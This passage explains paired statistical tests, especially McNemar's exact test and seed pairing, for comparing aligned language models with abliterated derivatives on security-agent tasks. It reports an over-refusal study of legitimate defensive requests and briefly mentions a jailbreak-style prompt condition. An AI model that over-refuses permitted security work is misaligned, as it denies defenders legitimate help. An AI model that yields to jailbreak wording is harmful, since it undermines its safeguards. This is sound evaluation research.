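# Paired statistical tests for comparing aligned and less-restricted language models

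## What is compared when an aligned model meets a less-restricted version of itself?

Researchers use paired statistical tests to judge whether two sets of results differ by more than chance would explain, when each result in one set has a natural partner in the other. These tests suit a common experiment in language model research, in which two versions of a model attempt the same tasks and the researcher wants to know whether one does better. Here, the versions differ in their safety training. An aligned model is a released model that its developer has trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and that the researcher uses as published. A less-restricted model is a version of the same model that someone has altered to refuse less. Distributors usually label such models "uncensored" or "abliterated". If the two versions differed only in their readiness to refuse, the gap between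 their results would measure how much refusal lowers performance, but they may well differ in other ways.

Much of the interest in this question comes from computer security, where defenders trying to confirm a bug make much the same requests as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study on Scale AI's research site, found that models refused legitimate defensive requests most often in system hardening (43.8%) and malware analysis (34.3%). A model that refuses less would plausibly do better at such work, but a higher score on one batch of tasks is not enough to show this. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on another.

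Researchers often compare language models without statistical tests or uncertainty estimates. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used either to compare results. Skipping them can leave a ranking with gaps that may be due to chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons.

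### Four model pairs and thirty tasks

David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, compared aligned and less-restricted versions of four models whose weights anyone can download. The models were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B A4B, Alibaba's programming model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion parameters, while Gemma 4 26B A4B has 26 billion but activates only about 4 billion of them as it runs (the "A" stands for "active", according to Google's *Gemma 4 31B* model card). Third parties made the less-restricted versions, which David and Gervais concede are "not perfect counterfactuals" because the modifications may have changed more than the models' refusals.

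The models worked as agents, using tools over many steps through a program instead of answering a single question. They worked on 30 small security tasks on local code with planted defects, six in each of five classes. In vulnerability localization, the agent must identify the file, function and root cause of a defect. In reachability validation, it must find out whether the vulnerable code can run in a local service. In proof of trigger, it must produce evidence that the defect can be triggered inside the sandbox. In patch verification, it must confirm that a fixed version blocks the same trigger. In report writing, it must present a finding with impact, evidence and a remedy, but without reusable attack details.

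All models ran in the same harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. The harness copies the task's files into a temporary workspace and sends the model a prompt. The model replies with an action in a fixed format. If the rules permit the action, the harness carries it out and returns the output to the model, which then replies with its next action. The run ends when the model submits a final document or reaches its limit on time or calls. An automatic check of the files, command outputs and submitted document then determines whether the model succeeded, regardless of whether it claims to have finished.

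A shared harness can still suit one model better than another. In early trials with a strict version, the aligned Gemma 31B failed mostly by listing files repeatedly or sending malformed commands. David and Gervais therefore used a more forgiving version for all the main runs. It includes the file list in the prompt, responds to repeated requests for that list by reading the first relevant file, and repairs two common mistakes in submitting the final document. On a subset of ten tasks, with five runs of each, this version reduced the aligned model's tool failures from all 50 runs to none. The aligned model still solved nothing, while the less-restricted model's successes rose from 5 to 10, so the gap between them doubled.

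### One row per run

A run is one attempt by one model at one task with one seed, the number that starts the random generator. Each model attempted each of the 30 tasks with five seeds, for 150 runs per model. A pair of runs consists of one run from each version of a model, with the same task and seed, so each model pair yields 150 pairs of runs. The four model pairs account for 1,200 of the study's 1,500 security runs. The other 300 come from the aligned Gemma 31B, which also attempted the tasks under two other prompts. It succeeded in 0.0% of runs when the prompt described the work as local, defensive and authorized, and in 0.7% when the prompt used jailbreak-style wording meant to reduce refusals. Its success rate with the ordinary prompt was also 0.7%.

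All the tests start from a table with one row per run. The entries below are invented to show the layout.

| Task | Seed | Model | Success | Grounding score | Tokens | Tool calls | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | aligned | 0 | 4 | 6,100 | 5 | 48 |
| A | 0 | less-restricted | 1 | 5 | 7,400 | 6 | 55 |
| A | 1 | aligned | 0 | 3 | 5,800 | 5 | 44 |
| A | 1 | less-restricted | 1 | 5 | 41,700 | 23 | 310 |
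| B | 0 | aligned | 0 | 3 | 6,900 | 7 | 61 |
| B | 0 | less-restricted | 0 | 4 | 7,000 | 6 | 58 |

Success is scored as 1 or 0. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. Token counts, tool calls and time measure the resources a run uses. The real table for one model pair has 300 such rows. Task A with seed 0 is a discordant pair, meaning exactly one of the two models succeeded. On task B with seed 0, both models failed.

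### The grounding score

A fluent report can describe a plausible bug that its author never looked at. To catch this, David and Gervais gave every run a grounding score from 0 to 5, one point for each piece of local evidence that the run read or named:

- the run read the expected file;
- the final document named that file;
- it named the expected symbol, such as the vulnerable function;
- it named the issue, with a term such as "path traversal";
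- it gave a term from the local evidence, for instance the operation that causes the defect.

Each task comes with a list of the expected files, symbols and terms. A program searches the run's tool calls and final document for those strings, ignoring case, and awards a point for each match without assessing meaning. In one task, the aligned Gemma 31B opened the right file and wrote a plausible report, but it blamed the function read_user_file when the defect was in open_user_file, and it failed the task. Given the same task and seed, the less-restricted derivative succeeded. It named the correct function, described the path traversal and linked it to how the code joined two strings.

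String matching makes the score easy to compute and repeatable, but somewhat crude. A report that names the right term only to dismiss it would presumably still earn the point. The forgiving harness also opens a relevant file for a model that keeps asking for the file list, so if the score counts that reading, a model sometimes gets the first point for something the harness did. David and Gervais checked the score against two independent language-model reviewers, which graded 120 Gemma runs on a four-point scale without being told which model had produced them. The reviewers' grades fell into the same bin as the automatic score in 57% and 60% of cases, and within one bin in 99% and 97%. That agreement is good enough for averages over 150 runs, but too weak to support much interpretation of one point on a single run.

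A high score does not guarantee success either. In a proof-of-trigger task, the less-restricted Gemma 31B named the right file and function and described the trigger, but it failed because it never produced the required executable check.

### What the four pairs showed

The grounding gap in the last column is the less-restricted model's mean score minus the aligned model's, worked out here from the published means.

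| Model pair | Aligned: successes | Less-restricted: successes | Aligned: mean grounding | Less-restricted: mean grounding | Grounding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 (0.7%) | 21 of 150 (14.0%) | 3.27 | 3.91 | +0.64 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 0 of 150 (0.0%) | 16 of 150 (10.7%) | 1.64 | 4.12 | +2.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 of 150 (5.3%) | 3 of 150 (2.0%) | 3.17 | 3.21 | +0.04 |
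| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 150 (3.3%) | 0 of 150 (0.0%) | 2.80 | 0.21 | −2.59 |

The less-restricted models do better as security agents in the Gemma rows, but the aligned model succeeds more often in the Qwen and Llama rows, by five runs in each case. Those two gaps probably have different causes. Both Qwen models read the expected files in every run and ground their reports about equally well. The less-restricted Llama could barely operate the tools. David and Gervais label 124 of its 150 runs as tool failures, against 35 for the aligned version, and its grounding score is close to zero.

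The Gemma gains are real successes on the benchmark, but they come from only some of its task classes. Neither version of either Gemma model solved any proof-of-trigger or patch-verification tasks, so all 21 successes of the less-restricted 31B model are in the other three classes. Visible refusals do not explain the 31B gap either, since the traces contain none. Much of the difference is in naming the right function. The less-restricted model named the expected symbol in 81% of runs and the aligned model in 41%. The grounding score is a sum of five yes-or-no points, so subtracting the published rates shows that this one field accounts for 0.40 of the 0.64 grounding gap. Whether alignment causes any of these differences is a separate question, and the study's non-security coding tasks are important evidence on it.

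### The vocabulary of testing

With five new seeds, the values in the 300 rows would change a little, and the gaps would shift. Statistical tests account for this by starting from an assumption called the null hypothesis. For the success column, the null hypothesis is that the aligned run and the less-restricted run in any pair had the same chance of succeeding. For the grounding column, it is that the two models would score the same on average.

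The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. For Gemma 31B, the less-restricted model had 20 more successes than the aligned model, and David and Gervais report a p-value of about 0.00001. Under those assumptions, a result at least that extreme would occur roughly once in 90,000 repetitions of the experiment.

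The words "all the other assumptions" matter because, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses, a p-value tests the entire set of assumptions at once, and a small one cannot show which of them is wrong. A test that treats the 150 pairs in the table of runs as independent makes a clearly doubtful assumption, because the pairs come in groups of five from the same task.

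People also often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which sets out the position of the American Statistical Association, rejects that reading and adds that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect. The Qwen pair's p-value of 0.18 does not mean there is an 18% chance that the two models are equally good, nor does it show that they are. The aligned model had more successes, eight to three, but there is too little data to rule out luck.

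By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. A type I error is a false alarm, in which a researcher declares a gap although the null hypothesis is true. If the test's assumptions hold, this cut-off produces false alarms in at most 5% of tests where no gap exists. The expected number of false alarms grows with the number of tests. The ranking that Chandrahas reanalysed had nine models and therefore 36 comparisons. If all nine models had been equally able, those comparisons would have produced up to 1.8 false alarms on average, which is why the correction was necessary. Testing four model pairs for both success and grounding already takes eight tests, and comparing tokens or time would add more.

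Power is the probability, fixed before the experiment, that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. If a less-restricted model's true success rate were two percentage points higher than its aligned counterpart's, we would expect about three extra successes in 150 pairs. No sensible test could distinguish that from chance, so the power to detect such a gap is low. The problem is worse on the proof-of-trigger and patch-verification tasks, where neither model ever succeeded, so their success rates cannot show a difference between them. David and Gervais report the number of runs when they discuss sample size but give no power calculation.

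Low power also creates apparent contradictions between studies. Greenland and colleagues consider two studies of the same true effect, each with 80% power. Both reach significance at most 64% of the time, and in 32% of cases only one does, purely by chance. A significant Gemma result beside a non-significant Qwen result is therefore not in itself evidence that the families differ. Testing for a difference requires comparing the gaps directly. Here they point in opposite directions, +13.3 points for Gemma 31B and −3.3 for Qwen, which is a better reason to suspect a real difference than the two p-values are.

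A confidence interval gives a range for the size of the gap. A 95% interval contains roughly those gap sizes that a test at the 0.05 cut-off would not reject, and a valid method for building such intervals captures the true value in 95% of its uses. The interval's width shows how precisely the gap has been estimated, which a p-value alone does not. For example, intervals of 12 to 15 and 1 to 26 around the Gemma 31B gap of 13.3 points would both exclude zero, but the wider one would be compatible with the less-restricted model gaining a great deal or almost nothing. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, though many still overstate how certain it is that a particular interval contains the true value.

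The interval also depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they must account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. David and Gervais used 30 tasks, and a claim about security work in general has to treat those tasks as a sample.

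### The analysis plan

David and Gervais match the runs by task and seed. For success, they report the gap in percentage points with a bootstrap 95% interval, computed by recalculating the gap on many resamples of the data. They test the gap with McNemar's exact test, which uses only the discordant pairs and which model won each one. They then average the differences within each task and run a task-blocked sign-permutation test on both success and grounding. This test treats each task, with all five of its seeds, as one unit and compares the observed mean gap with the gaps produced by randomly flipping the signs of the task differences. Tokens, tool calls and time usually have a few very large values, like the run of 41,700 tokens in the invented table, so the plan is to report medians with bootstrap intervals for these columns.

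The plan tests each of the four model pairs separately because the families differ in size, architecture and the origin of their derivatives. It leaves out mixed-effects models, a type of regression that would estimate variation between tasks and between runs together. David and Gervais left these models for later work because success rates in several task classes are close to zero.

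## Why pair runs by task, and what does pairing by seed add?

Some security tasks are much harder than others. If two models attempted different tasks, the one with the easier set would tend to score higher, and a researcher could not tell whether it was actually better. Pairing by task removes this problem because both models attempt the same tasks and the analysis uses only the difference between their results on each one. Pairing by seed also matches individual runs within a task, and whether that helps depends on what the seed controls.

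### How pairing reduces noise

Let A be the aligned model's score on a randomly chosen task and B the less-restricted model's score on the same task. The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its mean. On any task, the gap B − A differs from its own mean by B's deviation minus A's deviation. Squaring this gives the two squared deviations minus twice their product, and averaging over tasks gives

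Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average product of the two models' deviations from their mean scores. It is positive when the models tend to do well on the same tasks and badly on the same tasks. If a hard task lowers both scores by two points, the difference between the scores doesn't change. If the models had attempted unrelated tasks, the covariance would be zero and the effects of task difficulty would not cancel.

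The grounding scores below are invented.

| Task | Aligned | Less-restricted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| X | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

The covariance here is 2.0, so the formula gives 2.5 + 1.8 − 4.0 = 0.3, the variance of the last column. The standard error, which measures how far a sample mean typically falls from the true mean, is the square root of the variance divided by the number of tasks. Without pairing it is √(4.3/5), or 0.93, and the gap of 0.4 is less than half a standard error. With pairing it is √(0.3/5), or 0.24, and the gap is about 1.6 standard errors. Pairing makes the estimate of the gap almost four times as precise with the same ten scores, though five tasks are still too few for a firm conclusion.

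Miller (2024) set out this reasoning for language-model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and later work on evaluation statistics builds on it. Miller treats the questions as a sample and computes the standard error from the question-by-question differences between two models' scores. This reduces noise without extra runs. Miller also recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores.

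When both models' scores vary equally, pairing cuts the variance of the gap between them by a proportion equal to the scores' correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example gives a cut of only one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but this looks like an arithmetic slip, because the example's two variances of 1/12 and covariance of 1/24 give 1/12. Miller's estimate that a test needs 969 questions to detect a three-point gap with 80% power also uses the 1/9 figure. With the corrected variance, about 727 questions would be enough.

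Pairing helps less when one model almost never succeeds. The aligned Gemma 26B and the less-restricted Llama each failed all 150 runs. A score that never changes has zero covariance with any other, so pairing cannot reduce the variance of the success gap for either of those model pairs. The largest possible reduction is about 9% for Gemma 31B, with 1 and 21 successes, and about 54% for Qwen, with 8 and 3. These limits are reconstructed from the published totals and assume that whenever the weaker model succeeded, its partner did too. Pairing can help more with grounding scores because most of the models earn some points on most tasks.

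### Question noise and answer noise

A model's score also varies between runs of one task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this variation answer noise and separates it from question noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. The two variances add up to the total variance. Running each question several times and averaging reduces answer noise, but reducing question noise requires more questions.

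Wang illustrates the difference with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging several answers per problem lowers that threshold to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points, because pairing cancels much of the question noise and averaging removes most of the answer noise.

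Across more than 100,000 comparisons, Wang found that answer noise usually exceeds the question noise left after pairing. One comparison tested two training runs that began from the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The standard error from question noise was about a sixth of that from answer noise. Averaging results over five successive checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) raised the gap between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. An aligned model and its less-restricted derivative also share a starting point, so repeated runs may help in comparing them too.

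The balance between answer noise and question noise depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was similar. All of Wang's data are correctness scores, so grounding scores may behave differently. In David and Gervais's study, averaging five independent runs would divide each task's answer variance by five, but the question noise from having only 30 tasks would remain.

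The covariance in the formula can be split in the same way, into a part from task difficulty and a part from luck shared by two runs of the same task. Miller and Wang both set the second part to zero, assuming that the models' luck on a given task is independent. Pairing by seed can reduce noise further only if it makes that part positive.

### What a shared seed can control

A seed can do this through the environment. If it determines the order in which the harness lists files or the data that a simulated service returns, seeds 0 and 1 produce slightly different versions of the task. Matching by seed gives both models the same version, so it is a finer kind of pairing by task.

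A seed can also give both models' samplers, the programs that choose each token, the same random numbers. David and Gervais used seeds 0 to 4 for every task but do not explain what the seed controls. Their task files are fixed, so any benefit from pairing by seed would most likely have to come from the sampler.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, studied this kind of sharing, which they call coupled generation. It works as follows:

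1. Each model reads the prompt and its own response so far, then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The sampler draws a random number for every token, and both models use the same numbers.
3. For each model, the sampler adds a token's random number to the logarithm of its probability and selects the token with the highest sum. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the model selects each token with exactly the probability it assigned.
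4. Each model adds its own selected token to its response. The sampler then draws new shared numbers for the next position.

Pairing by seed doesn't change how each model behaves on its own, so each model's average score and the average gap between them stay the same. It changes only how their responses are paired. Two identical models would give identical responses if they shared random numbers. With separate random numbers, their responses would sometimes differ, and a researcher would need many runs to establish that the models were equally good.

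On a question with two possible one-token answers, the aligned model might give the correct answer with probability 0.4 and the less-restricted model with probability 0.6.

| Outcome | Separate random numbers | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Only the less-restricted model correct | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Only the aligned model correct | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Neither correct | 0.24 | 0.40 |
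| Average gap | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Variance of the gap | 0.48 | 0.16 |

When both models use the same random numbers, any draw that leads the aligned model to the correct answer also leads the less-restricted model to it, because the less-restricted model has a higher probability of answering correctly. The variance falls by two thirds, so a third as many runs give the same precision.

The saving is twice the covariance between the two scores, so it requires a positive correlation. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the correlation is positive for two-option questions like the one above, and for one-token answers from a larger vocabulary if the models are similar enough. From this they hypothesise that coupling will help whenever two models are sufficiently similar, for example fine-tuned or quantized versions of one base model (quantized models store their weights at lower precision). An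 aligned model and its less-restricted derivative fit that description, but the experiments compared models of different sizes, versions and precision, not uncensored or abliterated derivatives.

On computer science questions from MMLU, coupling let Corvelo Benz and colleagues compare Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters with 40% fewer samples at the same estimation error. The saving reached 75% for more similar models, but other pairs gained nothing. Coupling saved at least 10% of samples for about 40% of Qwen pairs on the MMLU questions, 61% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval, which requires whole functions. The evidence is mostly about very short responses, because the MMLU answers were single letters and the GSM8K answers were single numbers.

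Coupling also requires the models to share a vocabulary, because each random number is assigned to a particular token. A derivative model normally keeps its parent's vocabulary, so this is rarely a problem. For models with different vocabularies, Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting both to generate one character at a time, though the conversion is approximate and might change the models' relative performance.

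### Why the benefit may fade in an agent

An agent's run contains many model calls, and each depends on what came before. Suppose both models start with seed 0 and the same prompt. They may write the same opening words, but then one opens the file with the defect while the other opens a configuration file. The harness returns different text to each, so from then on the models respond to different prompts. Even a small difference in wording, such as a command that is one token longer, can mean that the random number used to sample a function name in one run is used to sample a comma in the other.

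The shared numbers are then unlikely to produce similar decisions. Some correlation could remain if the first few choices largely determine whether a run succeeds, for instance by sending both agents to the right file. This is an inference, since Corvelo Benz and colleagues did not test agents or tool use. Wang is more sceptical of fixed seeds in general, calling them "brittle" and useful only for the exact same model. The gains for similar models show that Wang's claim is too strong for short answers, but it may be nearly right for long agent runs.

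A fixed seed does not guarantee that even one model will repeat its own run. A server that processes several requests together may add numbers in a different order, and the rounding differences can change a token, even at temperature 0. Tools can also introduce differences, such as a timestamp in a log or a command that times out only when the machine is busy. Repeats can also vary less than expected. Wang found this in some Llama results, probably because of faulty settings. A researcher should therefore check that repeating a seed gives a similar run and that changing it gives a different one.

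If sharing a seed gives two runs nothing in common, pairing the aligned model's seed 0 with the less-restricted model's seed 0 is arbitrary, and seed 3 would do equally well. Wang therefore treats the runs as interchangeable and estimates variances as if using every possible pairing within a task. With five runs per model, each task has 25 pairings instead of 5, so 30 tasks have 750 instead of 150. The 750 pairings are not independent because they reuse the same 300 runs.

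Those pairings also allow a simple check on whether the seed matters. On each task, 5 pairings have matching seeds and 20 do not. If the two models succeed or fail together more often when the seeds match, the seed is probably making their outcomes correlate. If there is no difference, matching the seeds has achieved little or nothing. The four model pairs here have so few successes that only a strong effect would be visible in the success column, so it would be better to check the grounding scores.

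Pairing by task is useful whether or not the runs are also paired by seed. The task gap is the difference between two five-run averages, so it stays the same no matter how the researcher matches the seeds. But the matching can change the number of discordant pairs, and therefore the p-value of McNemar's test.

### What makes a pair valid

Pairing cancels only what the two runs have in common. If both models run the same tasks but the less-restricted one has a longer time limit, the gap includes the effect of the extra time, and no paired test can separate that effect from the difference between the models. Both runs therefore need the same prompt, tools, budget, sampling settings, chat template and quantization. David and Gervais's harness enforces the same limits on time and model calls, policy on how much text a model can see, and sampling settings for all comparable conditions.

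Models run with the same settings can still face unequal conditions. A more heavily quantized model may run faster and so fit more steps into the same number of minutes. David and Gervais matched quantization only "where possible", so this may have affected some comparisons. They recorded the quantization, model file fingerprint, chat template and generation settings of every run, so others can look for mismatches. The chat template is the fixed pattern of markers that separates instructions, user messages and replies. A derivative with an altered template might send malformed commands for reasons unrelated to refusal.

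Both models should also run at the temperature the researcher wants to study. Miller warns against lowering it just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct true-or-false answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

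For models that can reason before answering, the reasoning setting must match too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, part of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers did not shift until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. If only one model in a pair reasoned, a gap between them could come entirely from that setting.

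Kaplan also uses a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should find no difference beyond noise. A researcher can apply the same test to an agent harness by running the aligned model twice on every task, labeling the two batches as if they came from different models, and putting them through the full analysis. A clear gap would point to a fault in the setup, such as a server that slowed down between the batches.

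### Crashed and missing runs

Researchers should decide how to treat crashed runs before seeing the results. If the model caused the crash, by sending malformed commands or using up its budget, the run counts as a failure and stays in the data. If the cause was external, such as a power cut or a full disk, they should repeat the run with the same task, seed and settings. David and Gervais label tool failures and environment failures separately, but they give no rule for repeating or excluding runs. Their 1,500 saved runs match the number planned, so none appears to be missing.

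Excluding one model's crashes can create or widen a gap in success rates. If ten of the less-restricted Gemma 31B's failures had been crashes, dropping them would have raised its success rate from 14.0% to 15.0% with no additional successes. If a run can't be recovered, a test that uses individual pairs must also drop the run's partner. A test that uses task averages can keep the partner if the seed gives the runs nothing in common, since four runs still estimate the model's average on that task, only less precisely. The researcher should report how many runs each model lost and repeat the analysis twice, counting the missing runs first as failures and then as successes, to see whether the conclusion depends on them.

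## When is McNemar's exact test the right test for success and failure?

McNemar's exact test is suited to comparing two models when each run either succeeds or fails and is paired with a run of the other model. The test excludes pairs in which both models succeeded or both failed, then checks whether the remaining pairs favour one model more often than chance would explain. It assumes that the pairs are independent, so the p-value may be too small when runs come in groups of five per task.

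### Four kinds of pair

Two runs with two possible outcomes each make four kinds of pair, and counting them gives a two-by-two table. This is the table for Gemma 4 31B:

| | Aligned model succeeded | Aligned model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Less-restricted model succeeded | 0 | 21 |
| Less-restricted model failed | 1 | 128 |

David and Gervais published the success totals, 21 and 1, but not the table, so these four counts are reconstructed. Only two tables fit the totals, because the aligned model's single success either coincided with a success of the less-restricted model or did not. Only the table above gives the published p-value.

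Let b be the number of pairs in which only the less-restricted model succeeded, and c the number in which only the aligned model did. The gap in success rates is (b − c) divided by the number of pairs, here (21 − 1)/150, or 13.3 percentage points. Pairs in which both models succeeded or both failed don't affect the gap, because they add the same amount, one or zero, to each model's total.

Agreeing pairs do not affect the p-value either. Under the null hypothesis, the two runs in any pair have the same chance of success. Each model's chance is the probability that both succeed plus the probability that it alone succeeds. The first probability is the same for both models, so the second must be too. A discordant pair is therefore equally likely to favour either model, whether the task is easy or hard.

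The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the same rule for experiments in which a coin toss decides which member of each pair receives a treatment. If the treatment has no effect, the number of pairs that agree is fixed, and the tosses determine only whether the treated or the untreated member succeeds in each discordant pair.

Two sets of runs can disagree on many items without either being better. In a retest from *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven of them. Those changes must have split four to three, the most even split possible, so McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 1.

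The test ignores pairs that agree, so its p-value does not show how common disagreement is. Of the 150 Gemma 31B pairs, 60 come from proof-of-trigger and patch-verification tasks, which neither version ever solved. Deleting them would raise the gap from 13.3 to 22.2 points without changing the p-value. A researcher should report b, c and the number of pairs alongside the p-value. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design neutron instruments, reports the discordant counts so that readers can see "how much of a difference rests on how few episodes".

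### From the counts to a p-value

Under the null hypothesis, b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Statisticians call this a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability 1/2. The probability of exactly k heads in n tosses is C(n, k)/2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tosses come up heads. The two-sided p-value adds the probability of the observed split to that of every more lopsided one, then doubles the sum to cover equally lopsided results in the other direction:

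p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is b + c, and m is the smaller of b and c. If the formula gives more than 1, or if there are no discordant pairs, p is 1.

Gemma 31B has 22 discordant pairs. If we treat each as a fair coin toss, there are 2²², or 4,194,304, equally likely sequences. One sequence has no pair favouring the aligned model, and 22 have exactly one. Doubling this count of 23 for a two-sided test gives p = 46/4,194,304, or 0.0000110, which is the published value. If the aligned model's success had coincided with one of its partner's, the split would have been 20 to 0 and p would have been 0.0000019.

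For Gemma 26B and Llama, one of the two models never succeeded, so there were no joint successes and the totals determine the whole table. For Qwen, only one of several possible tables gives the published p-value. All the counts below are reconstructed from the published totals and, for Gemma 31B and Qwen, the published p-values.

| Model pair | Both succeeded | Only less-restricted (b) | Only aligned (c) | Neither | Exact p, recomputed | Published p |
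|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 21 | 1 | 128 | 0.0000110 | 0.0000110 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 0 | 16 | 0 | 134 | 0.0000305 | 0.0000305 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1 | 2 | 7 | 140 | 0.180 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 145 | 0.0625 | none |

The 150 Llama pairs provide little evidence because all but five agree. With five discordant pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, which comes from a 5 to 0 split. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six discordant pairs, however many pairs there are in total. One more success for the aligned Llama, with its partner still failing every run, would have lowered p to 0.031.

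*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) met the same limit when comparing an audio language model with human judges on eight or fewer clips at a time. It calls splits in which all five discordant clips favoured the same judge "underpowered directional misses". The term also fits the Llama result, because the less-restricted version had so many tool failures that it is very hard to believe the two versions are equally good.

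A researcher who tests all four model pairs can apply Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 4, the next by 3, and so on. The Gemma values become 0.000044 and 0.000092, so the correction changes nothing important here, but it matters for borderline results. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) compared a decision model for scientific agents with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 28 of its 30 exact McNemar tests were significant before the correction and 26 after it.

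### How seed matching changes the result

The Qwen totals, 3 successes for the less-restricted model and 8 for the aligned one, fit four different tables, which differ in how many successes the two models share.

| Both succeeded | Only less-restricted (b) | Only aligned (c) | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 0.227 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.0625 |

The gap is −3.3 points in every row. Each additional joint success lowers both b and c by one, so their difference stays the same while the number of discordant pairs falls. This makes the split more lopsided and lowers p. The published p-value of 0.18 fits only the table with one joint success.

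When a shared seed gives the two runs nothing in common, the number of joint successes depends partly on arbitrary labels. Suppose each model attempts a task five times, and the aligned model succeeds with seeds 0 and 1 while the less-restricted model succeeds with seeds 1 and 2. Matching by seed gives one joint success and one discordant pair in each direction. Renumbering the less-restricted model's runs could instead give two joint successes and no discordant pairs, or no joint successes and four discordant pairs, without changing how often either model succeeds.

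A researcher can check how much this matters by shuffling the seed labels within each task many times and recomputing p each time. The check is unnecessary for Qwen because all four possible p-values are above 0.05. The problem does not arise when each item has only one answer, because there is then only one way to pair the outputs. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used greedy generation, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, so each configuration produced one output for each of 635 rules.

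McNemar's test is still valid for Gemma 31B, but pairing did not make the test more sensitive or the estimated gap more precise, because no pair had two successes. The variance of the success difference, reconstructed from the table, is 0.129 per pair, compared with 0.127 for independent runs with the same success rates. For Qwen, the one pair with two successes lowers the variance by 16%, from 0.070 to 0.059.

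### Exact, asymptotic and mid-p versions

McNemar's original test replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve. The number b has mean (b + c)/2 and variance (b + c)/4 under the null hypothesis, so its distance from the mean in standard deviations is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

Statisticians call this version asymptotic because the approximation improves as the number of discordant pairs grows. A continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between b and c before dividing, which brings its p-values closer to the exact ones. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) shows that the corrected and exact p-values nearly coincide once b and c are both above 50. Researchers still use the corrected version, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026).

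A common rule is to switch to the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) follows it when comparing models that control robots. All four model pairs here fall below that threshold.

The mid-p version makes the exact test less strict by counting only half the probability of the observed split instead of all of it. When b and c differ, the mid-p value is the exact two-sided p-value minus C(n, m)/2ⁿ. For Llama's 5-to-0 split, subtracting 1/32 lowers the p-value from 0.0625 to 0.031, so the result is significant by the mid-p test but not by the exact test.

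These values are calculations from the reconstructed tables:

| Model pair | Exact | Mid-p | Asymptotic | Continuity-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
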